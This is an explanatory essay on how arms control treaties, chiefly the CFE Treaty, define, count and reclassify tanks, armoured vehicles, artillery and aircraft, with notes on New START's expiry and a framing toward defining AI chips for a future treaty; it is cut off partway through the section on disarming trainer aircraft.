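# How Arms Control Treaties Define the Equipment They Limit, and What This Means for AI Chips

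## How an arms treaty decides what it counts

Some arms control treaties ban a whole class of weapons, and others cap the number of weapons, such as tanks or missile launchers, that each party may have. Either way, the parties have to agree which objects the treaty covers. They do this in definitions, annexes and protocols that are often much longer than the limits themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union began doing this for long-range missiles in the early 1970s. The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact did it for tanks and aircraft in 1990, and most of the world did it for toxic chemicals a few years later. The US government already defines AI chips, the processors on which companies train AI models, in its export rules. A treaty that limited AI development by limiting chips would need a definition too.

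### Why the ceiling depends on the definition

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in 1990, allowed each of the two alliances' members 20,000 battle tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals. The effect of that limit depends on how the treaty defines a battle tank. A wheeled armoured vehicle with a large gun, for example, can do much of what a tracked tank does. If the definition covers such vehicles, each one counts toward the ceiling, and a state already over the ceiling has to destroy or convert some of its equipment. Otherwise, a state can build as many of them as it can afford and still comply. In the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), which sent the treaty to the Senate, President George H. W. Bush listed definitions and counting rules first among the difficult technical issues.

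Each party has a reason to want a definition that excludes its own borderline weapons, so that they don't count toward its ceiling, but includes similar weapons on the other side, which would otherwise be a threat the treaty doesn't limit. Because the same definition binds everyone, negotiators end up looking for a number or phrase that separates one side's model from the other's.

The CFE definition of artillery shows signs of such a bargain. It covers any future large-calibre gun built for direct fire (aimed straight at a visible target) that is also effective at indirect fire (against targets out of sight). The Soviet Union had a 100 mm anti-tank gun that was capable of indirect fire, though not accurately. According to the State Department analysis that the White House enclosed with the treaty, the parties compromised and left the gun out. Bargaining could also add a system to the count.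 Italy was developing the Centauro, a wheeled vehicle with a heavy gun, and the parties agreed to count it as a tank once it entered service.

Some exclusions have legitimate reasons. The CFE parties left out armoured ambulances because the Geneva Convention gives ambulances a special status, and they exempted historical collections because nobody plans to use them in an invasion. Drafters can have trouble telling sensible exemptions like these from self-serving ones, because the two can look much the same on paper.

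### The drafting devices

Negotiators have used a fairly small set of methods for defining what a treaty counts, and the outcome in most cases depended on how well one or two of them worked in practice.

- A description of function covers an object by the job it does, such as carrying an infantry squad under armour.
- A technical criterion covers an object by a property that somebody can measure, such as weight, calibre, range or processing performance.
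- An existing types list names the models that the parties have already agreed to place in a category.
- A counting rule determines which of the objects that meet a definition count against the ceiling, and which are exempt because of their holder, place or use.
- A conversion procedure lays down the physical changes that take an object out of a limited category.
- A purpose test covers an object unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, and the Chemical Weapons Convention rests on one.
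- A consultative body is a standing commission in which the parties settle questions of interpretation and update the technical annexes.

Function and purpose are easy to confuse. A tank's function is clear from how it is built, no matter who owns it. The purpose of an industrial chemical depends only on what its owner intends, because the same drum could be used to make a pesticide or a weapon.

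Drafters combine these devices because each has a weakness. A technical criterion is easy to check, but engineers can design equipment to fall just outside it. A description of function is harder to evade but easier to dispute. A list settles which current models count but does not cover new ones. The CFE Treaty uses every device above except the purpose test. Its definition of a battle tank opens with a description of function, adds minimum figures for weight and calibre, and gives the description priority over the figures. The State Department's analysts explained this priority by saying that a future vehicle might do a tank's job with a smaller but more capable gun, and the other parties would then have grounds to raise it in the treaty's Joint Consultative Group.

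When a new type or version of equipment enters service in the area the CFE treaty covers, its owner must notify the other parties, who then have 60 days to update the treaty's list of existing types. The update is not an amendment, so no parliament has to ratify it. If a state fails to notify, any other party may raise the matter in the Joint Consultative Group, and the state must explain itself. But the group decides by consensus, meaning that no member objects, so a state that has kept a vehicle off the list can also block a decision against itself. The other parties would then be left with whatever response the treaty and international law allow.

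Because of counting rules, a treaty's totals can differ from the equipment a country actually has. A tank that plainly meets the CFE definition does not count while it is in manufacture, in transit through the area, awaiting export, or awaiting disposal after its army has retired it. The nuclear treaties went further. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. It also counted conventional warheads on long-range ballistic missiles against the nuclear limit, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains. Neither rule describes what is physically on the aircraft or the missile, but both are useful because the two sides can apply them and get the same total.

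### Four ways out of a limit

A state that wants more weapons than a treaty's ceiling allows, without openly breaking the treaty, can build weapons that fall just below the treaty's threshold. If the treaty limits guns of a certain calibre or more, or missiles beyond a certain range, the state can build guns with a slightly smaller calibre or missiles with a slightly shorter range, which don't count towards the ceiling. If the negotiators chose the threshold well, a weapon just below it is distinctly worse than those the treaty limits; otherwise, it is nearly as good. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, did the equivalent when it redesigned its products around US export thresholds.

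A state can also modify an item it already owns. For example, removing the weapons and their controls from a two-seat combat aircraft leaves an unarmed trainer. When a treaty permits this and prescribes the steps, as treaties often do, the change is called a conversion, and the other parties may send inspectors to watch. The parties then argue about how hard it would be to put the weapons back.

A cheaper way to avoid a limit is to change the equipment's owner or label. Transferring units and equipment to another branch of the armed forces, such as moving unaltered tanks from the army to the navy, is called resubordination. Reclassification is the broader term for moving an item to another legal category, with or without a physical change. The CFE drafters foresaw some of this, and on the State Department's reading, tanks in naval units counted as in service with the conventional armed forces.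 Even so, equipment in the Soviet naval infantry and coastal defence forces required a separate pair of legally binding statements in June 1991.

Finally, the state can move the item out of the area the treaty covers. The CFE limits stopped at the Urals, so a tank in Siberia did not count toward them. The treaty's withdrawal clause partly addresses this by letting a state leave if another party's build-up outside the treaty's scope is large enough to threaten the balance inside the area. The clause offers no remedy other than withdrawal.

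These four courses differ in how easily a government can reverse them. Relabelling and moving leave the weapon unchanged, so a government can reverse them by issuing an order or transporting the weapon back by train. A modified aircraft has to be converted back in a workshop. A weapon designed to fall below the threshold may be impossible to upgrade past it quickly, unless its designers allowed for that. The four courses also differ in legality, since the treaty may expressly allow the step, may not cover it, or may forbid it in words that the owner interprets differently.

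### The agreements and their status today

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union covered strategic weapons, meaning nuclear missiles and bombers that could reach the other side's homeland. SALT I, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers on land and in submarines for five years. A separate treaty that year limited missile defences. The freeze lapsed in 1977, although both sides said they would continue to observe it. SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979, set equal ceilings on launchers and bombers. The US Senate never voted on it, and it never entered into force. Both governments observed it informally until the United States stopped doing so in 1986.

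START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, followed in July 1991, a few months before the Soviet Union dissolved. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine then took the Soviet Union's place in the treaty. START I required deep cuts, whereas SALT had mostly capped existing forces. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) notes that the US Defense Department described these cuts as the largest arms control reductions in history. START I expired on 5 December 2009. The narrower Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated US and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. The United States withdrew from it in 2019.

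The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. The two governments extended it in 2021 for five years, the maximum it allowed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, which ended inspections and data exchanges, but promised to stay within the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

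New START's limits now have no legal force. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides keep to them informally for another year, but the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead. His under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that New START "and its central limits have expired" (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). On 11 February, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them.

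At most, New START's limits survive as a conditional Russian promise that inspectors cannot check, and nothing firmer has followed. In July a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, accused Washington of choosing an arms race after it declined to observe the limits voluntarily, according to the Russian daily Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). In November the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance, expressed regret that Russia's proposal had failed, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

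No treaty cap on strategic weapons was legally in force between the lapse of SALT I in 1977 and START I's entry into force in 1994. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* therefore oversimplifies slightly when it describes New START's expiry as leaving these weapons without a treaty-bound cap for the first time since 1972.

Much of the American case against prolonging New START concerned what it did not count. DiNanno complained that it left out tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons, of which Russia has far more than the United States, and that it bound only one of America's nuclear rivals while China built up its arsenal. The treaty covered two of Russia's newer systems, a heavy missile and a hypersonic glide vehicle, but not its nuclear-powered cruise missile or underwater drone.

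The CFE Treaty entered into force in 1992. Besides the ceiling on tanks, it set four more for each group of states: 20,000 for artillery, 30,000 for armoured combat vehicles, 2,000 for attack helicopters and 6,800 for combat aircraft. These five categories make up its treaty-limited equipment. No single country could hold more than about a third of the total for both groups, which in practice constrained only the Soviet Union. By the end of the reduction period in 1995, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 52,000 items. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023. The NATO members and most of the other parties then suspended theirs. The treaty still formally exists because it has no expiry date.

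The Chemical Weapons Convention has held up much better. States began signing it in 1993, it entered into force in 1997, and more than 190 states now belong to it. It sets a limit of zero, so no party may develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, an international body in The Hague, inspects declared sites.

### What an AI chip is

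An AI chip is a processor that efficiently performs the calculations used to train or run AI models, chiefly the multiplication of very large tables of numbers. Companies that train the most capable models connect tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres and run them for weeks or months. A treaty on AI development might count chips because the other ingredients are hard to count. Code and data are easy to copy, and people take their ideas with them when they change jobs. Chips are physical objects, only a few firms can make advanced ones, and a large cluster needs buildings and a great deal of electricity. But a chip is harder to classify than a tank. It is more like a drum of chemicals, because the same processor can train a language model or forecast the weather, and its casing doesn't show how it has been used.

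## Tanks and armoured vehicles defined by weight and gun calibre

Article II of the CFE Treaty defines 25 terms. Most of its definitions of tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery describe what the equipment does, then give numbers that an inspector could check with a weighbridge and a tape measure. A separate protocol lists the models the parties had already agreed to put in each category.

### Battle tanks

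The treaty text hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) defines a battle tank as a self-propelled armoured fighting vehicle with heavy firepower, mainly from a high-velocity gun that can engage other armour. It has high cross-country mobility and protection, and carrying troops is not its main purpose. Battle tanks run on tracks, weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and have a gun of at least 75 mm calibre that can turn through 360 degrees, which in practice means a gun in a turret. The definition also covers any wheeled vehicle "entering into service" that meets all the other criteria.

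According to the State Department analysis that the White House sent to the Senate, the negotiators wrote the weight and calibre figures to decide which vehicles of 1990 were tanks, and every model they listed as a tank met them. The description is meant for later vehicles, and it takes priority over the figures. The drafters showed this by indenting the paragraph of figures beneath the description. The online copy at FAS runs the two paragraphs together, so its readers can't see which one prevails.

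The description also kept some vehicles out of the tank category in 1990. The Soviet BMP-3 is a tracked infantry carrier that weighs between 18 and 19 tonnes loaded and has a 100 mm gun in a rotating turret. By weight and gun calibre alone, it would count as a tank or come close. The parties listed it as an infantry fighting vehicle because its purpose is to carry an infantry squad.

The 16.5-tonne threshold was well below the weight of the tanks that mattered most. A Soviet T-72, for example, weighs more than 40 tonnes. To get a similar vehicle under the threshold, a designer would have to remove more than half its weight, much of it armour, which would make it far weaker.

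### What unladen weight leaves out

A tank gets heavier when its crew fills the fuel tanks and loads ammunition. For a vehicle near the line, that could be enough to change its category from one day to the next. The treaty therefore defines unladen weight as the weight of the vehicle without:

- ammunition
- fuel, oil and lubricants
- removable reactive armour (explosive panels that disrupt an incoming warhead)
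- spare parts, tools and accessories
- removable snorkelling equipment, for driving through deep water
- the crew and their personal kit

All of these exclusions lower the figure, so the rule favours the owner of a borderline vehicle. Reactive armour is probably the exclusion most open to abuse. An army could build a light hull and add reactive panels later, and the panels would not count toward the 16.5 tonnes. Ordinary bolt-on armour plates apparently do count, since they are not among the exclusions. If a state tried this, the other parties would have to rely on the description instead and argue that the vehicle had a tank's level of protection.

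### Armoured combat vehicles and artillery

The negotiators coined the term "armoured combat vehicle" for this treaty, according to FAS's *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, a history of the agreement. It covers three classes:

- An armoured personnel carrier is designed and equipped to carry a combat infantry squad and, "as a rule", has a weapon of less than 20 mm.
- An armoured infantry fighting vehicle also carries a squad, but it has a cannon of at least 20 mm and normally lets the troops fire from inside, under armour.
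- A heavy armament combat vehicle has a direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm, weighs at least 6.0 tonnes unladen, and fits neither of the other two classes nor the definition of a tank.

The 20 mm threshold can put vehicles with the same hull in different categories. The Dutch YPR-765 is a personnel carrier, but the version with a 25 mm cannon is an infantry fighting vehicle. Britain's AFV 432 also becomes an infantry fighting vehicle when fitted with a 30 mm Rarden cannon. The words "as a rule" and "normally" leave room for argument about unusual variants, and the parties settled most of these cases by naming the variants in the protocol.

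The heavy armament class covers most vehicles that have large guns but fail one of the tests for a tank. However, a reconnaissance vehicle with a gun smaller than 75 mm and no room for a squad fits none of the three classes. Britain's Scorpion, which has a 76 mm gun, is on the treaty's list of heavy armament vehicles. The Scimitar, which is nearly the same vehicle but has a 30 mm cannon, is on no list. It does fit the general description of an armoured combat vehicle, which requires only self-propulsion, armour and cross-country ability. The State Department's analysts thought that this description took precedence over the three classes, but the 1990 lists don't support that reading.

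Artillery means large-calibre systems that engage ground targets mainly by indirect fire. The minimum calibre is 100 mm for guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers. An 81 mm mortar on an American M113 carrier therefore isn't artillery, but a 107 mm mortar on a related vehicle is. Age makes no difference, so the list includes Skoda howitzers with a 1914 model number. Calibre alone did not decide every case. The parties listed the Soviet BS-3, a 100 mm field gun, but not an inaccurate Soviet anti-tank gun of the same calibre.

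### The list of named models

FAS's *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) gives the lists as they stood at signature on 19 November 1990. The tank list has 24 entries, from the American M-1 to the T-34 of the Second World War, in two columns, roughly one for NATO's equipment and one for the Warsaw Pact's. The T-54, T-55 and T-72 appear in both columns because Germany had acquired East Germany's equipment at unification, a few weeks before the signing.

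Each list of limited equipment is followed by a statement that all models and versions of a listed type belong to that type. The State Department's analysis of the protocol calls this the type rule and uses the M-60 as an example. The single entry "M-60" covers the M-60A1, the M-60A3 and another variant, which all look much alike. The rule kept the lists short. It also stopped an army from giving a tank a new suffix and claiming that it was no longer on the list.

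The rule exempts versions of personnel carriers and infantry fighting vehicles that the parties had named as look-alikes. This exception is narrow. Only one version of the Soviet BTR-40, the BTR-40 CP, is on the look-alike list, so every other BTR-40 counts, even one that cannot carry troops. A party with an unusual variant therefore had to negotiate its exemption by name; otherwise the vehicle counted. The parties also argued over the MT-LB, a Soviet vehicle that could tow guns or carry infantry, and dealt with it in a footnote.

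To support the lists, each party gave the others photographs of its equipment from the side, the front and above. The protocol fixed the size of the prints and required a striped measuring gauge in every picture. For tanks and heavy armament vehicles, the owner also had to state the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. A photograph can show tracks and a turret but not weight, so the other parties depended on the owner's figure for weight. By signing the protocol, they agreed to the lists but not to each other's technical data, and each state was responsible only for the accuracy of its own. A vehicle's category therefore depended on the agreed list, even if someone later disputed its weight.

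### Sorting the heavy armament vehicles

Most vehicles on the heavy armament list have a gun large enough for a tank, so each must have failed some other test in the tank definition. The table applies the tests to six of them. The weights are rounded from commonly published figures and include the combat load, so the unladen weights are somewhat lower.

| Vehicle | Runs on | Loaded weight | Main gun | Full traverse? | Why it is not a battle tank |
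|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-76, Soviet amphibious light tank | Tracks | 14 t | 76 mm | Yes | Too light |
| AMX-13, French light tank | Tracks | 15 t | 75 mm or larger | Yes | Too light |
| M-24, American light tank | Tracks | 18 t | 75 mm | Yes | Presumably too light when unladen |
| JPK-90, West German tank destroyer | Tracks | 27 t | 90 mm | No | Gun in the hull |
| ISU-152, Soviet assault gun | Tracks | 46 t | 152 mm | No | Gun in the hull |
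| AMX-10RC, French reconnaissance vehicle | Wheels | 16 t | 105 mm | Yes | Wheeled and already in service; also too light |

Armies call the PT-76 and the AMX-13 light tanks, but the treaty does not count them as tanks because they weigh too little. The ISU-152 is heavier than a T-72 and has a much bigger gun, but it does not count as a tank either, because its gun is mounted in the front of the hull and moves only a few degrees to either side. The gun's calibre is well above the treaty's minimum for artillery, but the vehicle does not count as artillery because it was built mainly for direct fire. The treaty therefore puts this 46-tonne assault gun in the same class as the Scorpion, which weighs about 8 tonnes.

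The M-24 is harder to explain. It has tracks, a turret and a gun of exactly 75 mm, so only its weight can keep it out of the tank category. Loaded, it weighs nearly two tonnes more than the 16.5-tonne threshold. Without its fuel, ammunition, tools and five-man crew, it might fall below the threshold or stay slightly above it. Norway rebuilt some of its M-24s with a 90 mm gun and called them the NM-116, which the parties listed as a battle tank. If the State Department was right that every listed tank met the figures, the rebuilt vehicle was above the threshold. In that case, either the original was slightly lighter and fell below it, or the parties put the original in the heavy armament class for some other reason.

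The rule on wheeled vehicles exists because the parties agreed to count Italy's Centauro as a tank. The Centauro has a 105 mm gun in a turret and weighs about 25 tonnes loaded, so it meets every criterion for a tank except that it has eight wheels instead of tracks.

France's AMX-10RC also has wheels and a 105 mm gun, but it was in service before 1990, and the rule covers only vehicles that entered service later. The AMX-10RC and the other five wheeled vehicles on the heavy armament list were too light to be tanks anyway, so the cut-off made no difference to them in 1990, even though it looks like a concession to France. It could have made a difference later, because under the type rule every later version of the AMX-10RC is also a heavy armament vehicle. On a plain reading, France could have added armour until the vehicle weighed more than 16.5 tonnes without having to count it as a tank.

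### How the updates went

The Centauro entered service in the early 1990s, but for years nobody added it to the list of tanks. The final document of the first review conference, held in Vienna in May 1996, records that the protocol had "not been updated since the Treaty's conclusion" (*Slotdocument inzake de eerste Toetsingsconferentie*, 1996, Dutch government copy at wetten.overheid.nl). The parties had otherwise been active under the treaty, carrying out more than 2,500 inspections by then. But the protocol required them only to begin an update within 60 days of a notification and set no deadline for finishing it.

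The conference instructed the Joint Consultative Group to update the lists and correct any inaccuracies, including by removing models that did not meet the treaty's criteria. This suggests that some of the original entries were wrong. The conference also instructed the group to consider a yearly update and an electronic version in all the official languages.

The definitions of ground weapons seem to have caused less trouble than the lists. The annexes in FAS's *Final Document of the First Conference* (1996) set out the definitions the parties had discussed, which include combat aircraft and armoured bridge-layers but not battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles or artillery. The parties did leave one question about armoured vehicles to the consultative group, which was how to provide more transparency about ambulances built on the chassis of a personnel carrier. These ambulances neither count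 towards the limits nor have to be reported.

Five years later the lists were still not fully up to date. When the parties met again from 28 May to 1 June 2001, they acknowledged that the group had not completely carried out its instructions (OSCE, *Formal Conclusions of the Second Conference*, 2001). Russia suspended the treaty on 12 December 2007, and the other parties had no Russian data after that (UK Ministry of Defence, 2015).

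An out-of-date list did not exempt new weapons, because the ceilings applied to everything that met the definitions, including equipment developed later. France's Leclerc, a tank of more than 50 tonnes that entered service after 1990, counted whether or not anyone had listed it. Delays in updating the list mattered more for borderline vehicles, because the list was most useful where the parties could read the definition in two ways. Updates needed no ratification, but all the parties had to agree on each one.

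### Why the class mattered

The ceilings differed by class, and each of the two groups of states had to stay within all of them.

| Equipment | Ceiling for each group | Of which in active units |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 |
| All armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles and heavy armament vehicles together | 18,000 | no separate limit |
| Heavy armament vehicles alone | 1,500 | no separate limit |
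| Artillery | 20,000 | 17,000 |

Anything above the limit for active units had to go into designated storage sites. A group could have 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, of which at most 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles or heavy armament vehicles, and at most 1,500 could be heavy armament vehicles. A group with all 1,500 heavy armament vehicles could also have 16,500 infantry fighting vehicles and 12,000 personnel carriers. A vehicle classed as a personnel carrier rather than an infantry fighting vehicle, for example because its gun was smaller than 20 mm, counted towards the limit of 30,000 but not the limit of 18,000.

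For tanks, the effect was stronger. A state that built a 16-tonne light tank would not have to count it towards the ceiling of 20,000 tanks, but the vehicle would count towards a limit of only 1,500, which the state shared with its whole group. This lower limit probably did as much as the weight threshold to discourage states from building underweight tanks.

The treaty also set lower ceilings for zones within Europe. In the innermost zone (Germany, the Benelux countries, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary), each group could have 7,500 tanks, 11,250 armoured combat vehicles and 5,000 artillery pieces in active units. The limit on armoured combat vehicles in this zone did not distinguish between classes, so a group could have used all 11,250 places for infantry fighting vehicles and kept its personnel carriers elsewhere.

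No single country could have more than 13,300 tanks, 20,000 armoured combat vehicles and 13,700 artillery pieces. The negotiators had also planned a binding limit on the two groups combined, which for tanks would have been 40,000. But if one state had deployed one tank too many, all 22 parties, including the United States, would have been in breach, so the negotiators moved the combined figures to the preamble, where they are not binding.

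Both groups were over the ceilings for all three kinds of ground equipment when they signed. The figures in FAS's *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty* show what each side declared:

| Equipment | Ceiling | NATO members | Warsaw Pact members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 33,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 26,953 |

The Warsaw Pact was so far over the tank ceiling that it would have had to make large cuts under any plausible weight threshold. NATO, by contrast, was only 620 pieces over the artillery ceiling. The artillery list includes more than a dozen NATO models of 105 mm, while most of the Warsaw Pact's guns and howitzers on it are 120 mm or larger. If the negotiators had set the threshold at 110 mm instead of 100 mm, NATO would probably have been under the ceiling from the start, and the Warsaw Pact would still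 have had to destroy thousands of guns.

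## Vehicles, trainers and helicopters modified to fall outside the limits

The treaty let owners of the MT-LB, a light tracked carrier, remove it from the count of armoured combat vehicles by replacing some of its seats with ammunition racks. If the Soviet Union had been required to count all its MT-LBs, the Warsaw Pact's excess of armoured combat vehicles at signature would have been about 8,900 larger. The treaty had comparable procedures for two-seat training aircraft and some armed helicopters. All of this equipment stayed in military service, so the other parties wanted a way to check that the owner had made the change and had not reversed it.

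### The MT-LB

The MT-LB has thin armour and usually a single machine gun. The Soviet Union's East European allies used it to carry infantry. The Soviet army did the same in the far north, where the vehicle copes well with snow and ice, but it used most of its MT-LBs as tractors to tow anti-tank guns. The treaty did not limit those guns, and the Soviet negotiators insisted that it should not cover the tractors either. This was a problem for NATO because the tractors had seats for a squad and so could also serve as personnel carriers.

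The two sides settled the matter in a footnote to the list of personnel carriers, which FAS reproduces. The footnote allowed a party to turn an MT-LB into an MT-LB-AT, a look-alike that did not count, by removing the squad seating on the left-hand side and welding ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. The party had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to do this and could do it anywhere, whereas it had to destroy tanks at declared reduction sites, which inspectors could visit. Any unmodified MT-LB still counted as a personnel carrier.

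The Soviet Union reported that it had modified all but 1,300 of its 10,200 MT-LBs by the day the treaty was signed. The 8,900 modified vehicles equalled almost a third of the ceiling for the whole Warsaw Pact. The 1991 settlement on naval and coastal forces included a further 753 conversions.

The welds made the change harder to reverse, because soldiers could lift out a loose rack in minutes but would need cutting tools to remove a welded one. The footnote does not mention the seats on the right, so a modified vehicle could presumably still carry the crew of the gun it towed. The stated aim was only to stop it from carrying a combat infantry squad, and the treaty does not specify the size of a squad.

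Even so, the conversion was minor. It left the hull, engine, tracks and armour unchanged, and the owner did not have to destroy the seats. A workshop could probably cut out the racks and refit the seats within a day. The US government accepted the procedure because it thought the racks removed the troop-carrying capacity as effectively as the changes NATO armies had made to many of their look-alikes. A stricter standard might also have brought those NATO vehicles under the limits.

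The usual ways of removing an armoured vehicle from the count were harsher. Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, the owner could cut large sections out of the hull, blow the vehicle up with two explosive charges, or drop a wrecking ball on it until the hull cracked in at least three places. In general, the vehicle had to be impossible to restore for military use. A state could also convert some armoured vehicles into bulldozers, fire engines and other civilian machines, but it could not return these to its armed forces, and no state could convert more than 3,000. The Soviet Union removed almost three times that many MT-LBs from the count and kept them in its army.

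### Look-alikes

A look-alike has the same chassis as a personnel carrier or infantry fighting vehicle and resembles it from outside. It has no cannon or gun of 20 mm or more, and it has been built or modified so that it cannot carry an infantry squad. The owner must report look-alikes to the other parties but does not have to count them toward the limits. Heavy armament combat vehicles have no look-alike category, so every version counts.

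The parties needed the category because armies use the hulls of their personnel carriers for many other jobs. The 1990 lists include command posts, radio vehicles and recovery vehicles, but some of the listed vehicles have serious weapons. Britain's Striker, a relative of the Spartan carrier, fires anti-tank missiles. The American M125 has an 81 mm mortar, which the parties evidently did not regard as a "cannon or gun". An army could therefore have any number of vehicles like these two, as long as they had no room for a squad.

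The difference is inside the vehicle, so an inspector cannot confirm its category by walking around it. The parties therefore exchanged photographs of the interiors, which had to show the feature that made each vehicle a look-alike. Under the *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, as reproduced in British law, inspectors may also check that a declared look-alike cannot carry a squad, and may require its crew to open the doors and hatches. They look in from outside, and the owner may shroud sensitive equipment.

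This was probably enough for the MT-LB-AT, since an inspector at an open door could see the racks and the missing seats. Judging whether all six welds were sound would have been harder. Command vehicles were a different problem because a cloth covering secret radios could also hide a bench. Inspectors could dispute the vehicle's status, but this provision did not allow them to climb in and lift the cloth.

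### Russia's ambulances

The treaty exempts ambulances built on a personnel carrier's chassis but sets no physical test for them. It does not require stretchers, for example, or the removal of a squad's seats.

The US government told Congress in June 1998 that Russia had left more than 180 armoured combat vehicles out of its July 1997 data by marking them as ambulances, according to Boese, in *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue*. Russia was within its overall limits at the time, and the US government did not consider the violations it had found militarily significant.

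Russia's data for January 1999 suggested that units at two of the suspect sites no longer had improperly marked ambulances. But a US-led inspection then found more around Sevastopol, the Black Sea naval base, where Russia's declared number of personnel carriers had fallen correspondingly. The US State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control Agreements and Nonproliferation Agreements*, which covers 2001, concluded that Russia might simply have moved some of the vehicles.

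Some of the ambulances were BTR-70s and BTR-80s, eight-wheeled carriers with side doors so small that medics could hardly get a stretcher through. Russian officials said they had solved this problem. They also pointed out that their own inspectors often saw more ambulances than this at American and German sites. The Americans replied that the number of ambulances was not the issue. In the cases that concerned them, a motorised rifle battalion's personnel carriers had been replaced by vehicles whose only modification was a red cross, and these were parked among the battalion's fighting equipment.

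The American argument seems stronger. A battalion may well need ambulances, but it would not normally replace its troop carriers with them, and the doors are hard to explain. However, the evidence comes almost entirely from the American side, since both the findings and the Russian replies are known mainly through US government reports.

Ukraine also redesignated about 150 armoured combat vehicles as ambulances in the autumn of 2000. The U.S. State Department considered this a problem only if the ambulances were replacing carriers in combat units, as in Russia. This distinction is reasonable, but inspectors can apply it only if they know which vehicles a unit had before. A definition that required stretcher fittings and a wide door would have been easier to check.

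### Undeclared look-alikes and new versions

Look-alikes do not count toward any ceiling, so a government gains no extra room under the limits by leaving them out of its reports, but it does avoid scrutiny. Inspectors who do not know that a unit has look-alikes are less likely to ask for the doors to be opened, and an undeclared vehicle could still have all its seats and be able to carry troops.

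Russia refused to declare two kinds of look-alike vehicle, the MT-LBu and the IRM (an engineering vehicle related to the BMP-1), even though the IRM is on the treaty's own list. The U.S. State Department's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) lists an "apparent failure" by Armenia to declare all of its MT-LBu look-alikes, but gives no number and treats the issue as an old one with no new developments. NATO countries carried out five inspections in Armenia during the period the report covers, but Armenia did not change its position.

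A more serious accusation in the same document is that Russia reported some infantry fighting vehicles as look-alikes and later did not report them at all. Infantry fighting vehicles count against two ceilings, so this would have lowered Russia's declared totals. Nobody could check by then, because Russia had refused every inspection since December 2007, 90 of them by the end of November 2010.

The MT-LB caused a new argument in 2001, when Russia sent small numbers of two new versions, the Kondor and the Berkut, to Chechnya. Both had more armour and a better engine than the original, and reportedly carried a crew of two and a squad of at least eight. The U.S. State Department interpreted the definitions to mean that the Berkut, which had a heavy machine gun, was a personnel carrier and that the Kondor, which had a 30 mm gun, was an infantry fighting vehicle. Russia described both as tractors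 under test, much as Soviet negotiators had described the MT-LB in 1990.

The treaty exempts equipment that a state uses only for research and development. About a dozen of the vehicles were undergoing "military tests" in a war zone. This was a loose use of the word "tests", but the Americans stopped short of calling it a violation. A dozen vehicles would have made little difference, but if Russia had replaced its MT-LB-ATs with the new versions, it would have regained thousands of troop carriers, too many for the testing exemption to plausibly cover.

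### Disarming trainer aircraft

Many air forces had two-seat versions of their fighters and bombers, in which an instructor could fly with a student. Some of these could still drop bombs or fire missiles, so they counted as combat aircraft unless the owner disarmed them.

Aircraft designed for basic flying training did not count, even if they had limited armament for weapons practice. For example, the parties listed one version of the Alpha Jet, the Alpha Jet A, as a combat aircraft and another, the Alpha Jet E, as a primary trainer.

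For the two-seat combat types, the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions* named seven eligible models:

- Su-15U
- Su-17U
- MiG-15U
- MiG-21U
- MiG-23U
- MiG-25U
- UIL-28

States could not add models to the list later. All seven models on it were Soviet designs. NATO's members chose not to use the procedure because they trained pilots on two-seat versions of modern aircraft such as the F-16, which could also fight and were too valuable to disarm. The Soviet models were mostly versions of older aircraft with limited use in combat. Each country could reclassify at most 550 aircraft, including no more than 130 MiG-25Us, and had to finish reclassifying them within 40 months of the treaty's entry into force.

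The owner had to remove the attachments for weapons, or make them unusable where they were part of the airframe. It also had to remove the controls for selecting and firing weapons, and any aiming equipment that was not part of the navigation or flight controls. It had to remove the equipment for reconnaissance and electronic warfare, such as jamming enemy radar, because the treaty's definition of combat aircraft includes versions of a combat type that do only those jobs. Finally, it had to take out the wiring for all these systems or, if that was impractical, cut out sections wherever technicians could reach.

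At least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of each model, the owner sent the other parties a diagram of the aircraft's weapon systems, a list of the parts to be removed, and photographs of each part's position before and after removal. This gave the other parties time to object to the plan and showed their inspectors where to look.
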